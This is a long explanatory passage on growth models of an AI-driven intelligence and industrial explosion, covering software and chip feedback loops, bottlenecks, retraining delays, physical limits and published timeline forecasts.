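A software loop speeds up only if the returns to research are above 1, and nobody knows whether they are. Automated production has no such threshold. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why with a simple equation for an economy in which machines can do everything workers do:

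Y = A × K + B × L

Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the fixed number of workers, and B is the productivity of a worker. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never changes, output grows exponentially as long as people reinvest enough of it. If technology improves steadily, even if slowly, A rises and growth accelerates.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI can supply researchers. The industrial stage therefore has the firmest support in economic theory, but it depends on robots that don't yet exist.

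Fixed resources weaken this conclusion in the long run. Land and minerals earn less than 5% of income today. If they keep a 5% weight in production and their quantity can't grow, each machine produces 11% less once the stock of machines has grown tenfold, and 29% less once it has grown a thousandfold. Without new technology, growth eventually stops, but this would hardly affect the first few doublings. With new technology, growth settles at 20 times the rate at which technology improves, so 1% annual progress would give about 20% annual growth, which is far faster than any modern economy has sustained but far slower than doubling every year.

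### Could it actually happen?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) introduces an interview with Binder by saying that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, and Binder partly agrees. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that economists who forecast slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. The calculation still narrows the disagreement, because someone who accepts full automation but expects 3% growth has to explain what would happen to all the output that factories could reinvest.

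Growth might slow because people won't want that much output. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, or about four years at the 14-month pace, so demand for ordinary goods could support the start of an industrial explosion but not a long one. After that, growth would depend on new kinds of goods, military rivalry, or owners who want more industry for its own sake.

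Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Many of them don't matter here, because a shortage of babysitters or singers wouldn't slow the production of steel. But if people still had to do one in twenty of the tasks industry depends on, industry could grow only twentyfold before workers ran short, according to Binder. At 14 months per doubling, that would take only about five years. Unless the remaining tasks were automated by then, growth would slow to the pace at which they were automated.

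Regulation is harder to assess. Binder thinks a ban in one country would mostly move the factories to another, where the profits would be enormous. Forethought's summary of the interview gives a doubling time of roughly a year even under "heavy regulation". The published calculations support this only for rules that cause delays. If building materials waited two years instead of six months, the economy would double in about 17 months instead of 13, before counting costlier mining and energy. Part 3 of the series, which has the fastest growth rates, leaves out the time spent on permits. A cap on the number of power plants or robots would instead limit the size of the economy directly.

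The most serious weakness for modeling an intelligence explosion is that the tables average different kinds of production together. Even 398 industries are too few to show a shortage of one particular machine. The capital figures are coarser, because the government publishes them for only about 70 broad industries. Binder's model therefore gives a chip factory the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, although chip factories need far more. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy that can make everything it uses, but American companies buy their most advanced chips mainly from Taiwan, and chipmakers buy the machines that print them from the Netherlands.

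These errors would hardly matter if industry needed few chips, as it does in Binder's central case, where data centres make up only 0.5% of the fast-growing economy. If one server with eight chips replaces 130 workers, about ten million chips could replace the entire American workforce. But the brain's computing power could plausibly be up to about a hundred times higher than this case assumes, and replacing the same workforce would then take a billion chips. Under its current plans, ASML's output of lithography machines would at best double every two years and eight months. If robots needed that much computing power, their number could grow no faster than the supply of chips to run them, even if steel production grew faster.

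## How do the stages strengthen one another?

A shortage of chips can slow both software research and the spread of robots, so easing the shortage helps both. A feedback loop too weak to speed up alone might therefore do so with help from another. Davidson and colleagues worked out when this happens by modeling the economy as a network in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Growth becomes "explosive" when the growth rate keeps rising.

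### Two loops that would fade alone

A simplified version with two fields, software and chips, shows the idea. Let S be the efficiency of software and H the computing power that a dollar buys. If spending on chips stays constant, the supply of AI labour is proportional to S × H. AI does a share f of the research in each field, a fixed human staff does the rest, and doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^f. As in the research equation, β expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then:

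growth rate of S = constant × S^(f_S − β_S) × H^(f_S)

growth rate of H = constant × H^(f_H − β_H) × S^(f_H)

If β_S is larger than f_S, better software slows software research on balance, because the remaining ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour can make up for it. Better chips, however, speed it up. The same applies to chip research, with the roles reversed. The two together accelerate if the spillovers between them outweigh what is left of the diminishing returns within each:

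f_S × f_H > (β_S − f_S) × (β_H − f_H)

Multiplying this out and dividing by β_S × β_H gives a simpler condition:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Suppose β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, and AI does half of software research and 12% of chip research. Dividing each share by its β gives 0.5 for software and 0.6 for chips. Both are below 1, so either loop would fade alone. Their sum is 1.1, so together they accelerate, though only slightly.

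### The condition for the whole economy

The full model adds ordinary production and general research, which raises productivity across the economy. Both matter because a richer economy can buy more chips. Growth is explosive if:

f_P + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/(β_G × labour share) > 1

Here f_P is the share of production that AI does, and f_G is the share of general research that it does. The labour share, which is labour's weight in production, appears because higher productivity also leads people to build more machines, which raises output again.

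Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. With a labour share of 0.6, three cases come out as follows:

| | Production | Software | Hardware | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all software research and nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI does 20% of hardware research and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
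| AI does all software research and 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

The first two cases are exactly at the threshold, where growth is exponential but doesn't speed up. In the third, small contributions from the other sectors push the total well past 1. Doing about 13% of the work in all four sectors would be enough, so AI wouldn't need to dominate any of them.

Full automation of production adds 1 by itself, which matches the steady doubling of a fully automated industry. Any automated research on top of that makes growth accelerate.

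### Where the six years come from

Davidson and colleagues' simulation of the third case, based on recent trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years. A much cruder calculation gives a similar date and shows what that date depends on.

When AI does all software research and β_S is 1, software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Doubling computing power doubles the growth rate, which then stays constant until computing power changes again. Suppose software efficiency initially triples every year and the computing power a dollar buys initially doubles every two years. Suppose also that spending on chips and the number of human chip researchers stay constant, nobody duplicates work, and new chips replace old ones immediately.

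| | Software gain after 3 years | Software gain after 6 years | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips never improve | 27-fold | 730-fold | none |
| People do all chip research | 260-fold | 100-million-fold | none |
| AI does 5% of chip research | 350-fold | trillion-fold | about 7 years |
| AI does 20% of chip research | 3,300-fold | past the end date | 3.6 years |

Chips improve only about 15-fold in six years in the third row, compared with about 6-fold in the second. Nearly all the growth is in software, but better chips determine how fast it happens. After three years the two rows are still so close that an observer could hardly tell which path the world was on, although only one is explosive.

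Forethought guesses that software reaches its ceiling after a trillion-fold gain, or 12 orders of magnitude. In the third row, software would get there about a year before the end date. The software term in the condition would then fall to zero, and 5% automation elsewhere adds up to only 0.33. The explosion would fade unless AI had meanwhile taken over much more of chip research or production. The six-year result is therefore good evidence that modest help from chips could make software progress extremely fast, if the values of β are right, but much weaker evidence that the whole economy would follow.

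### Why chip research weighs so much

Each percentage point of automation adds 0.05 to the sum in hardware research but only 0.01 in software research and about 0.005 in general research. Hardware counts five times as much as software because, relative to the gains they brought, ideas for better chips have become harder to find much more slowly than ideas for better software. This seems at odds with the attention that software-only scenarios get. Taken literally, the model suggests that people worried about an explosion should watch for AI doing a fifth of chip research at least as closely as for AI doing all the research at an AI company.

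People usually defend the focus on software by arguing that AI will automate it sooner and that its feedback loop is quicker, since testing a chip requires a physical process, as Oettl points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026). The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how soon anyone would notice.

It is also unclear what 20% of chip research means. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of its research budget measures how strongly that input affects research effort. If an input takes 20% of the budget, using 1% more of it raises effort by 0.2%. On this reading, AI does 20% of chip research when AI labour takes 20% of the spending. Forethought assumes that human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to hardware research, so AI would have to do one third of that thinking.

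Counting tasks would give a very different answer. Design software has placed circuits and drawn wires for decades, and engineers could not design a modern chip without it. By that count, computers probably automated more than 20% of the tasks long ago, yet Moore's Law never accelerated. Either those tasks account for little of the research budget, or the equation overestimates the effect of partial automation.

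The loops also run through different companies, so the spillovers between them depend on access to each other's products. If an AI company kept its best models from chipmakers, or a chipmaker kept its best chips from AI companies, each loop would lose much of the other's help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point about organisations instead of technologies. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and finds that sharing improvements can make a group of organisations self-amplifying even if none of them would be alone.

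### Growth that pays for more computers

Research isn't the only link between the stages, because income from better AI also pays for more chips. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model, self-sustaining acceleration requires:

core loop + indirect economic loop + direct economic loop > 1

The core loop is the software loop, but there are also two economic loops. In the indirect economic loop, income pays for larger training runs and more data, which make AI more capable even if algorithms never improve. In the direct economic loop, income pays for chips to run experiments and AI researchers, so algorithms improve faster. Both economic loops disappear if more capable AI doesn't raise income.

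There is little sign yet that AI is raising productivity across the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The effect is also small in the network model, where automating 5% of production and general research adds only about 0.08 to the sum.

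The loop looks much stronger for a single AI company, whose revenue can grow quickly while the economy hardly changes. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled every year, but most of their budgets come from investors who expect future profits. Their money lets the loop run faster than revenue alone would allow, but the loop could weaken abruptly if they lost confidence, even while AI kept improving.

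A company or an industry can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Spending that triples every year would go from 1% of world output to 81% in four years. Well before that, AI companies would "run out of GDP", as Cunningham and colleagues put it, and their spending could then grow only as fast as the economy. Companies that have the money may also be unable to build data centres. Local opposition in the United States helped to stop at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

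Rising investment can still speed up software progress a great deal before it reaches that limit. If software is exactly on the edge, tripling the stock of chips triples the pace of software progress, whoever pays for them. The boom in AI investment could therefore produce several years of acceleration without any feedback through the wider economy. The effect would be smaller if researchers duplicated one another's work, and the pace would stop rising when investment stopped growing.

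### Does the slowest task hold everything back?

The figures of 5% and 20% depend on an assumption that many economists would reject, namely that extra AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour, if enough of it is available. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that can't replace one another so easily. (Charles Jones, whose research equation most of these models use, is a different economist.)

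Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at the tasks it can do, while people do the rest on the same total budget. Research then speeds up by at most:

(1 − AI's share of tasks)^(−1/(1 − σ))

As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. At σ = 0.5, AI that does 20% of the tasks in chip research can make it at most 1.6 times as fast, and AI that does 5% can make it at most 1.1 times as fast. In Davidson and colleagues' analysis, 20% is the point where chip research alone could sustain exponential growth forever. The two results differ so much because σ is effectively 1 in the simple condition.

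Jones also shows why further improvements in AI would have less effect as AI gets better. A 1% improvement in AI raises the rate of progress by 1% times the share of research spending that goes to machines. When tasks are complements, that share falls as AI improves, because a laboratory needs to spend less on the tasks that have become cheap. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks at the same cost as people and takes 20% of the budget. If it becomes 100 times as cost-effective at those tasks and σ is 0.5, its share of the budget falls to 2.4%. In the network condition, the hardware term would drop from 1 to about 0.12.

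Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They are right on this point. If the share of tasks that need people falls from 80% to 40% and then to 20%, the limit on the speed of research at σ = 0.5 rises from 1.6 times to 6 and then 25. Each halving of the share quadruples the limit, and a limit that keeps rising need not stop an explosion. Tadepalli reaches the same conclusion for software alone.

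But accepting this reply means giving up the most striking part of the result. If tasks are complements, automating a fixed 5% of chip research contributes almost nothing in the long run, and the effect depends on how quickly the automated share rises to 50% and then 95%. There is decent evidence on this for software but hardly any for chip research, where physical tasks would probably be the last to be automated.

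Bottlenecks could also occur twice. A shortage of laboratory work could slow research in one field, and the delay could then spread to fields that depend on it, just as gains do. Jones warns of such "double bottlenecks" in the effect of AI on the whole economy.

### A model with more friction

Epoch AI's *GATE* represents many of these delays directly. In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power enables automation, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested. An imaginary planner decides how much to spend on chips, research, other equipment and consumption.

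In *GATE*, AI's share of tasks rises with the amount of effective compute in the largest training run, starting at one threshold and reaching 100% at another. If the thresholds are seven orders of magnitude apart, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another seventh of the tasks that people did at the start. The reply to Jones needs this mechanism, in which the same growth that creates bottlenecks also removes them. But *GATE* guarantees the outcome by assuming that enough compute automates every task. In an optional version of the model, investors suspect that automation might stop short of 100%, so they invest less.

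Several other features slow the loop down:

- New chip technology spreads only as companies replace or add chips. If chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year and the total stock is constant, half of the stock is still old after 2.3 years. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, that takes less than six months.
- Expanding the supply of chips quickly costs disproportionately more.
- Progress slows as technology approaches its limits. When software has covered half the distance to its ceiling, counted in orders of magnitude, its growth rate is half what it would otherwise be.
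- Total computing power can't exceed what the Earth can cool. *GATE* sets the limit by allowing chips to use 1% of the solar energy the planet receives.

Such limits rule out a singularity, though growth can still be very fast for a time. *GATE* leaves out AI's effect on general research, but this matters less than it might seem, because at a β of 3.1 even complete automation of that research adds only 0.54 to the sum in the network condition.

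The two models differ more in how they treat AI research. In *GATE*, research on software and chips depends on how much money goes into it, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. The model can't show AI taking over its own research years before it transforms other work, which is how most staged accounts begin. The network model is therefore better suited to the start, and *GATE* to the later stages, when chips, factories and the economy grow together. Even for those stages, Epoch AI warns that the planner in *GATE*'s basic version, who sees all the benefits of research, would invest more than competing companies do, so that version probably makes growth too fast.

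### How likely is acceleration?

Forethought combines the loops in much the same way as the network model, by adding up their returns to research. If AI does all the work in each field, the returns r are simply 1/β, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Its rough probabilities of acceleration, leaving aside regulation and conflict, are:

| Loops | Alone | Together with the earlier loops |
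|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

These figures are consistent with one another. If the loops were independent and at least one had to be strong enough alone, the combined probabilities would be 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. If the weaker loops could succeed only when the strongest one did, the probabilities would be 65% and 80%. Forethought's figures fall in between, which makes sense because the loops share some weaknesses. Both hardware loops are weaker if more computing power doesn't make AI much more intelligent, and all three are weaker if more intelligence doesn't help research much. Adding the loops' returns together raises the probabilities somewhat, since two loops with an r of 0.6 would each fail alone but succeed together.

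The 65% for chip technology is harder to reconcile with Forethought's estimate of r. Forethought starts from a historical value of about 5 and lowers it to 3 because AI would replace only the thinking. It then doubles the figure to 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and lowers it to 4 because the easiest discoveries have already been made. If the central estimate is 4, a 35% chance that the true value is below 1 would imply a typical error of about 36-fold. Forethought also lowers the estimate to account for physical limits but doesn't say by how much. If that brought the central estimate down to 2, the typical error would still be sixfold.

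So most of the doubt about chip technology must come from outside the calculation, perhaps from the bottlenecks that Jones describes or from the possibility that the history of Moore's Law is a poor guide to research by AI. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they make the probabilities informed guesses rather than results of the growth model. The same is true of the 90%, which depends mostly on robots that can build more robots.

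Forethought also describes three ways one stage might lead to the next. In its gradual scenario, the software and chip technology feedback loops together are too weak to accelerate progress, and growth picks up slowly once AI and robots can expand chip production. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and the hardware loops drive growth later. In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI finds ways to design chips and build factories much faster, so the hardware loops are already fast when software approaches its ceiling.

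The network model helps explain the difference between the last two. Software's term is only about 1 even when AI does all the research, and it falls as software approaches its ceiling. Progress would then slow unless AI's share of chip research or production rose quickly enough to offset that fall. An early software explosion makes such a rise more likely by supplying better AI, but it also leaves less time for it.

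## How long would each stage take, and what sets the pace?

If software improvements run out before AI has sped up chip research, further progress has to wait for better chips. The length of the delay depends on how long each feedback loop takes to complete one cycle, which the growth equations mostly treat as zero.

### Delays and first jumps

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) compares these delays and the jump in speed each loop might get when AI takes over the work.

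| Loop | Main delay | Jump in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, days or weeks to fine-tune one | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | Months to bring a new technology into factories, and many more to print a stock of chips | 2 to 4 times with AI designers that think 100 times as fast as people, 4 to 14 times with a perfect design |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Probably the smallest, no figure given |

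The chip figures come from interviews about how much AI could increase computing power per dollar. The interviewees thought very fast AI designers might raise it by 1.5 to 4 times within a year. A perfect processor design might raise it by 10 to 100 times, and the 4 to 14 in the table is based on this taking two years. A perfect design can't be improved, so the higher range is a one-time gain and not a pace that chip research could sustain.

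Chip production gains least at first, partly because the supply of chips for AI training may already be growing very fast by then. Companies can increase that supply by giving AI training a larger share of all chips, but only until training uses all of them.

Forethought thinks the handover from people to AI could take anywhere from months to decades, and expects it to be fastest in software and slowest in chip production.

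### Does retraining block a software explosion?

An obvious objection to a very fast software explosion is that training a new model takes three months. However quickly the AIs doing the research think of improvements, they can't get smarter themselves until the next model is ready.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before AI finds improvements twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The company can use a sixth doubling to achieve this, by training an equally capable model with half the calculations. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

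Retraining always adds one to the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress, which matters most for the most extreme explosions. If one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining would raise the requirement to two. Under Davidson and Houlden's central values, software must double about 20 times before the pace doubles, so one more doubling would hardly matter.

This argument assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. If AI takes over research suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days, the delay costs more. Forethought explores this case with a toy model in which half of a company's computing power searches for better algorithms and the other half keeps training the AI. Like the research equation, the model has a mathematical end date, which serves here as a measure of the explosion's length:

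| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

(The lower rows also start with faster software progress, so not all of the difference between rows comes from the first column.)

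With 100-day training runs, retraining makes the explosion roughly three times as long, and only extreme assumptions bring it below ten months. With 30-day runs, retraining makes it about twice as long. It is therefore worth knowing how long training runs will be when AI takes over AI research, and companies have a good reason to shorten them before then.

The toy model understates how much retraining slows progress because it keeps training the same AI, so earlier work is never lost. The objection concerns models that have to start again from nothing, and Ege Erdil, a sceptic of fast timelines, has made a version with that stricter rule. In another way the toy model overstates the slowdown, because it leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools around a finished model or cheaper ways of running it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines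 Update* that adding training time to the model they use at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made very fast explosions less likely.

Training also needs data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that companies now improve their data by drawing on people, for instance by paying experts to demonstrate how they work. Once AI is better than the experts, their demonstrations no longer help, and AI has to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow a software explosion but not stop it, because AI can already learn some skills beyond the human level by trial and error. Trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, so the delay would probably be longest for skills that are hard to check this way, such as research judgement.

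### Why the cycle has to shrink

The toy model produces end dates because its improvements take effect continuously. Ord instead starts from the fact that feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, for example, the sound gets louder each time it crosses the room. If the loudspeaker is 30 metres away, the volume rises about every tenth of a second. In AI research, each step can take months or years.

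The length of a step is the generation time. Ord's theorem, published in August 2026, gives two conditions that growth must meet to reach infinity by a fixed date:

- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the steps together must exceed every finite amount.

Suppose each step doubles AI capability, and the first takes 8 months. In one version, every step takes half as long as the one before. In the other, the time per step also halves at first but can never fall below a month.

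| Step | Length if steps keep halving | Finished in month | Length with a one-month floor | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 8 | 8 months | 8 |
| 2 | 4 months | 12 | 4 months | 12 |
| 3 | 2 months | 14 | 2 months | 14 |
| 4 | 1 month | 15 | 1 month | 15 |
| 5 | 15 days | 15.5 | 1 month | 16 |
| 10 | 11 hours | just before 16 | 1 month | 21 |
| 40 | 0.00004 seconds | just before 16 | 1 month | 51 |
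| All steps | | 16 | | no end date |

The two series are identical for the first 15 months, so nobody could tell them apart during that time. After that, the first series becomes absurd, because by the fortieth step AI would have to find an improvement, train a successor and put it to work in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date if the steps shorten too slowly, however large the gain from each one. If the steps take a month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, their total length grows without limit. If those divisors are raised to the power of 1.01, infinitely many steps fit into about 100 months. Growth then reaches infinity in that time even if the gains shrink from 1 to a half to a third and so on.

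Ord's result undermines the end dates in the standard models, but it doesn't mean that progress would be slow. If the one-month floor stays but the gains grow, the first month could multiply capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16, and each later month by the square of the previous month's factor. Capability would never become infinite, but it would pass a total of 40 doublings in the sixth month. Ord also points out that just doing everything ten times as fast would fit a decade of ordinary progress into a year.

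The floor does change the likely shape of an explosion. If each step raises capability by a constant proportion, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth speeds up only while the steps are getting shorter, during the shift from human speed to machine speed. Once the steps can't shrink further, growth continues at a steady and possibly very high rate, then levels off as AI approaches whatever limits its capability.

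### How short can the cycles get?

Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds to decades. AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) in seconds. Improvements to pretraining, the first and largest part of training, take months to have an effect, and developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography could take decades.

The quickest of these loops is a poor guide to the pace of the whole explosion. Forethought suggests that progress could in theory become 100 times as fast as it has been recently, with effective compute doubling about once a day. Its evidence for software is that companies can test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and that selected improvements of this kind have been equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. But that increase is only two to five doublings, which at one a day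 would be used up within a week unless AI kept finding new improvements. Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements if the rest of the system stays the same, as the model does when it only rewrites its scaffold.

Longer cycles don't rule out fast growth, but they require more from each round. Suppose each loop had to deliver a thousandfold gain in six years, with cycle lengths chosen only for illustration:

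| Loop | Shortest cycle | Cycles in six years | Gain needed per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 month | 72 | 10% |
| Chip technology | 6 months | 12 | 78% |
| Chip production | 2 years | 3 | tenfold |

For software, 10% a month is about the recent rate of improvement, so the first row requires no acceleration. Chips have never improved by 78% every six months, but new designs for existing factories might make that possible for a few cycles. The last row is the most demanding because the industry would have to grow roughly tenfold every two years, three times in a row, while TSMC forecasts that much growth in AI chip revenue over five years. If factories took one year instead of two, each cycle would need only about a threefold increase.

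Builders don't wait for one factory to open before they start the next, so production wouldn't rise in three large steps. But robots and AI that run on a factory's chips can't help until those chips exist. Shortening construction would therefore help a lot, even if it didn't make the factories any better. An early software explosion could also have its largest effect on the later stages by shortening construction, provided that AI can speed up installing machines as well as designing buildings.

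### Where the limits come from

How long a stage lasts also depends on how far it can go. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from production on Earth. Using all the energy the Sun emits would raise the production figure to 14. The chip figure comes from Landauer's limit on the energy that computing needs, and is probably optimistic. The software and production figures come from simple chains of estimates.

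Forethought compared AI training with human learning to gauge how much AI software could improve. It estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, or 10^15 a second for some 30 years. It assumed that the first AI to match top human experts would take 10^29 operations to train. If an operation in the AI were as useful as one in the brain, training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, and software could improve by at least that much.

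The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives in concentrated study, often with poor material. Brains also had to fit biological constraints, and their design came from evolution's blind search. Forethought therefore adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which gives a range of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

Both parts of the sum are uncertain. Estimates of the brain's computing power span about four orders of magnitude, and the 4 to 10 comes from informed guesses. The 10^29 may also be out of date. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. If AI can match top experts at about that scale, it starts only two orders of magnitude behind the brain, and the remaining room falls to between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude. Software's ceiling would be the same, but companies would have covered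 three orders of magnitude of the distance before AI took over.

The production estimate starts from electricity use. In early 2025 data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the world total. Forethought supposes that AI's share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would increase AI's electricity use 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. AI would then use about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is also the limit *GATE* assumes. Capturing the Sun's whole output would allow a further billionfold increase.

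The hundredfold increase would require chipmakers to build many more factories, but the rest of the economy could stay roughly the same size, and companies have already achieved part of that increase since early 2025. The 3,000-fold increase would require doubling the world's energy supply more than eleven times, which would itself be an industrial explosion. Political objections to covering so much land with solar panels would begin long before the expansion reached physical limits.

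Forethought converts these figures into jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software would add about four such jumps, chip technology two, and production two to five. The conversion assumes that capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has so far, which is far from certain over a range this wide.

Dividing the room by a pace of progress gives a rough idea of how long each loop could run:

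| Loop | Orders of magnitude | Pace | Time to use up the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Recent pace, about 3.2-fold a year | 24 years |
| Software | 12 | Ten times the recent pace | 2.4 years |
| Chip technology | 6 | Pace since 2000, doubling every 2.7 years | 54 years |
| Chip technology | 6 | Ten times that pace | 5.4 years |
| Production on Earth | 5 | Doubling every one to three years, as in a fully automated industry | 17 to 50 years |

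These times overlap, so they can't be added together. They show that a software explosion could be over within a few years, while production would have room to grow for decades unless its doubling time fell far below a year. An explosion also doesn't have to reach its limits to change the world, since even the first three orders of magnitude of software improvement would equal about six years of progress at the recent pace.

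### What produces a gradual, bumpy or rapid explosion?

Forethought's three scenarios combine the strength of the loops with their delays and their limits. Each one needs its own set of assumptions:

| Scenario | Software | Chips and factories | Resulting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Returns too low to accelerate, even with help from chip research | Factories take years to build, but physical limits are far away | Starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, and ends with doublings in months or less |
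| Bumpy | High returns at first, but little room beyond about 3 orders of magnitude | Delays stay long because AI has not improved enough to remove them | A rapid burst, a slowdown, then a second and longer acceleration |
| Rapid | High returns and at least 6 orders of magnitude of room | Much better AI shortens the delays before software slows down | Months of software progress that run straight into fast hardware progress |

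In the gradual scenario, computing power is the bottleneck from the start, so growth depends on how quickly people and robots can build chip factories and the power plants to supply them. Electricity matters most in this scenario because no advance comes quickly enough to get much more computing out of existing power plants.

The bumpy scenario could happen if AI makes real gains in software early on but those gains soon run out. For example, AI might remove most of the waste from training, after which further progress would require larger experiments and therefore more chips. The slowdown would last about as long as it takes to make new chips in quantity. That could be a year if new designs suit existing factories, or three to five years if chipmakers have to build new factories and bring them to full output.

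The rapid scenario requires more than the other two because, even if returns to software stay high, AI must also cut delays in industries where it has only just begun to work. This is less plausible for factories, which have to wait for scarce machines, than for chip design, where existing production lines can make the new designs. A rapid explosion would therefore probably move from software into chip design without a pause and reach its next obstacle when the existing lines could provide no further gains.

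### What dates do forecasters give?

A stage's length can't be inferred from its start date, but forecasts often conflate the two. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, by about 2030 AI might have automated enough of the economy to survive without people. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later.

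*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75%. At 65%, the stage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting less than a year later than in the scenario and lasting about 50% longer.

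AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that the milestone would come after October 2070, so even colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence can disagree by decades about the slow end of the range.

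In November the group changed its dates again, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from that study that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave this a chance of less than 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

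They reached this date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and extending the share of work that AI does at Anthropic gives late 2027. Staff reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median as early as February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on the same company's figures from the same few months. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution is at most about 1.5 times, not 1.7. When a result was almost impossible according to a model's forecast three months earlier, either the model or the measurement could be wrong.

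Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI restated its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a forecast, but the company can devote most of its computing power to it.

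Other forecasters expect a much longer wait, at least for broader milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), assuming it happens this century. Erdil also argues for a wait of decades. Jones and Tonetti expect little acceleration in the economy as a whole before 2060.

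| Forecast | When AI takes over AI research | Length of the stage, or a later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 scenario | Coding in early 2027 | Superintelligence within about a year |
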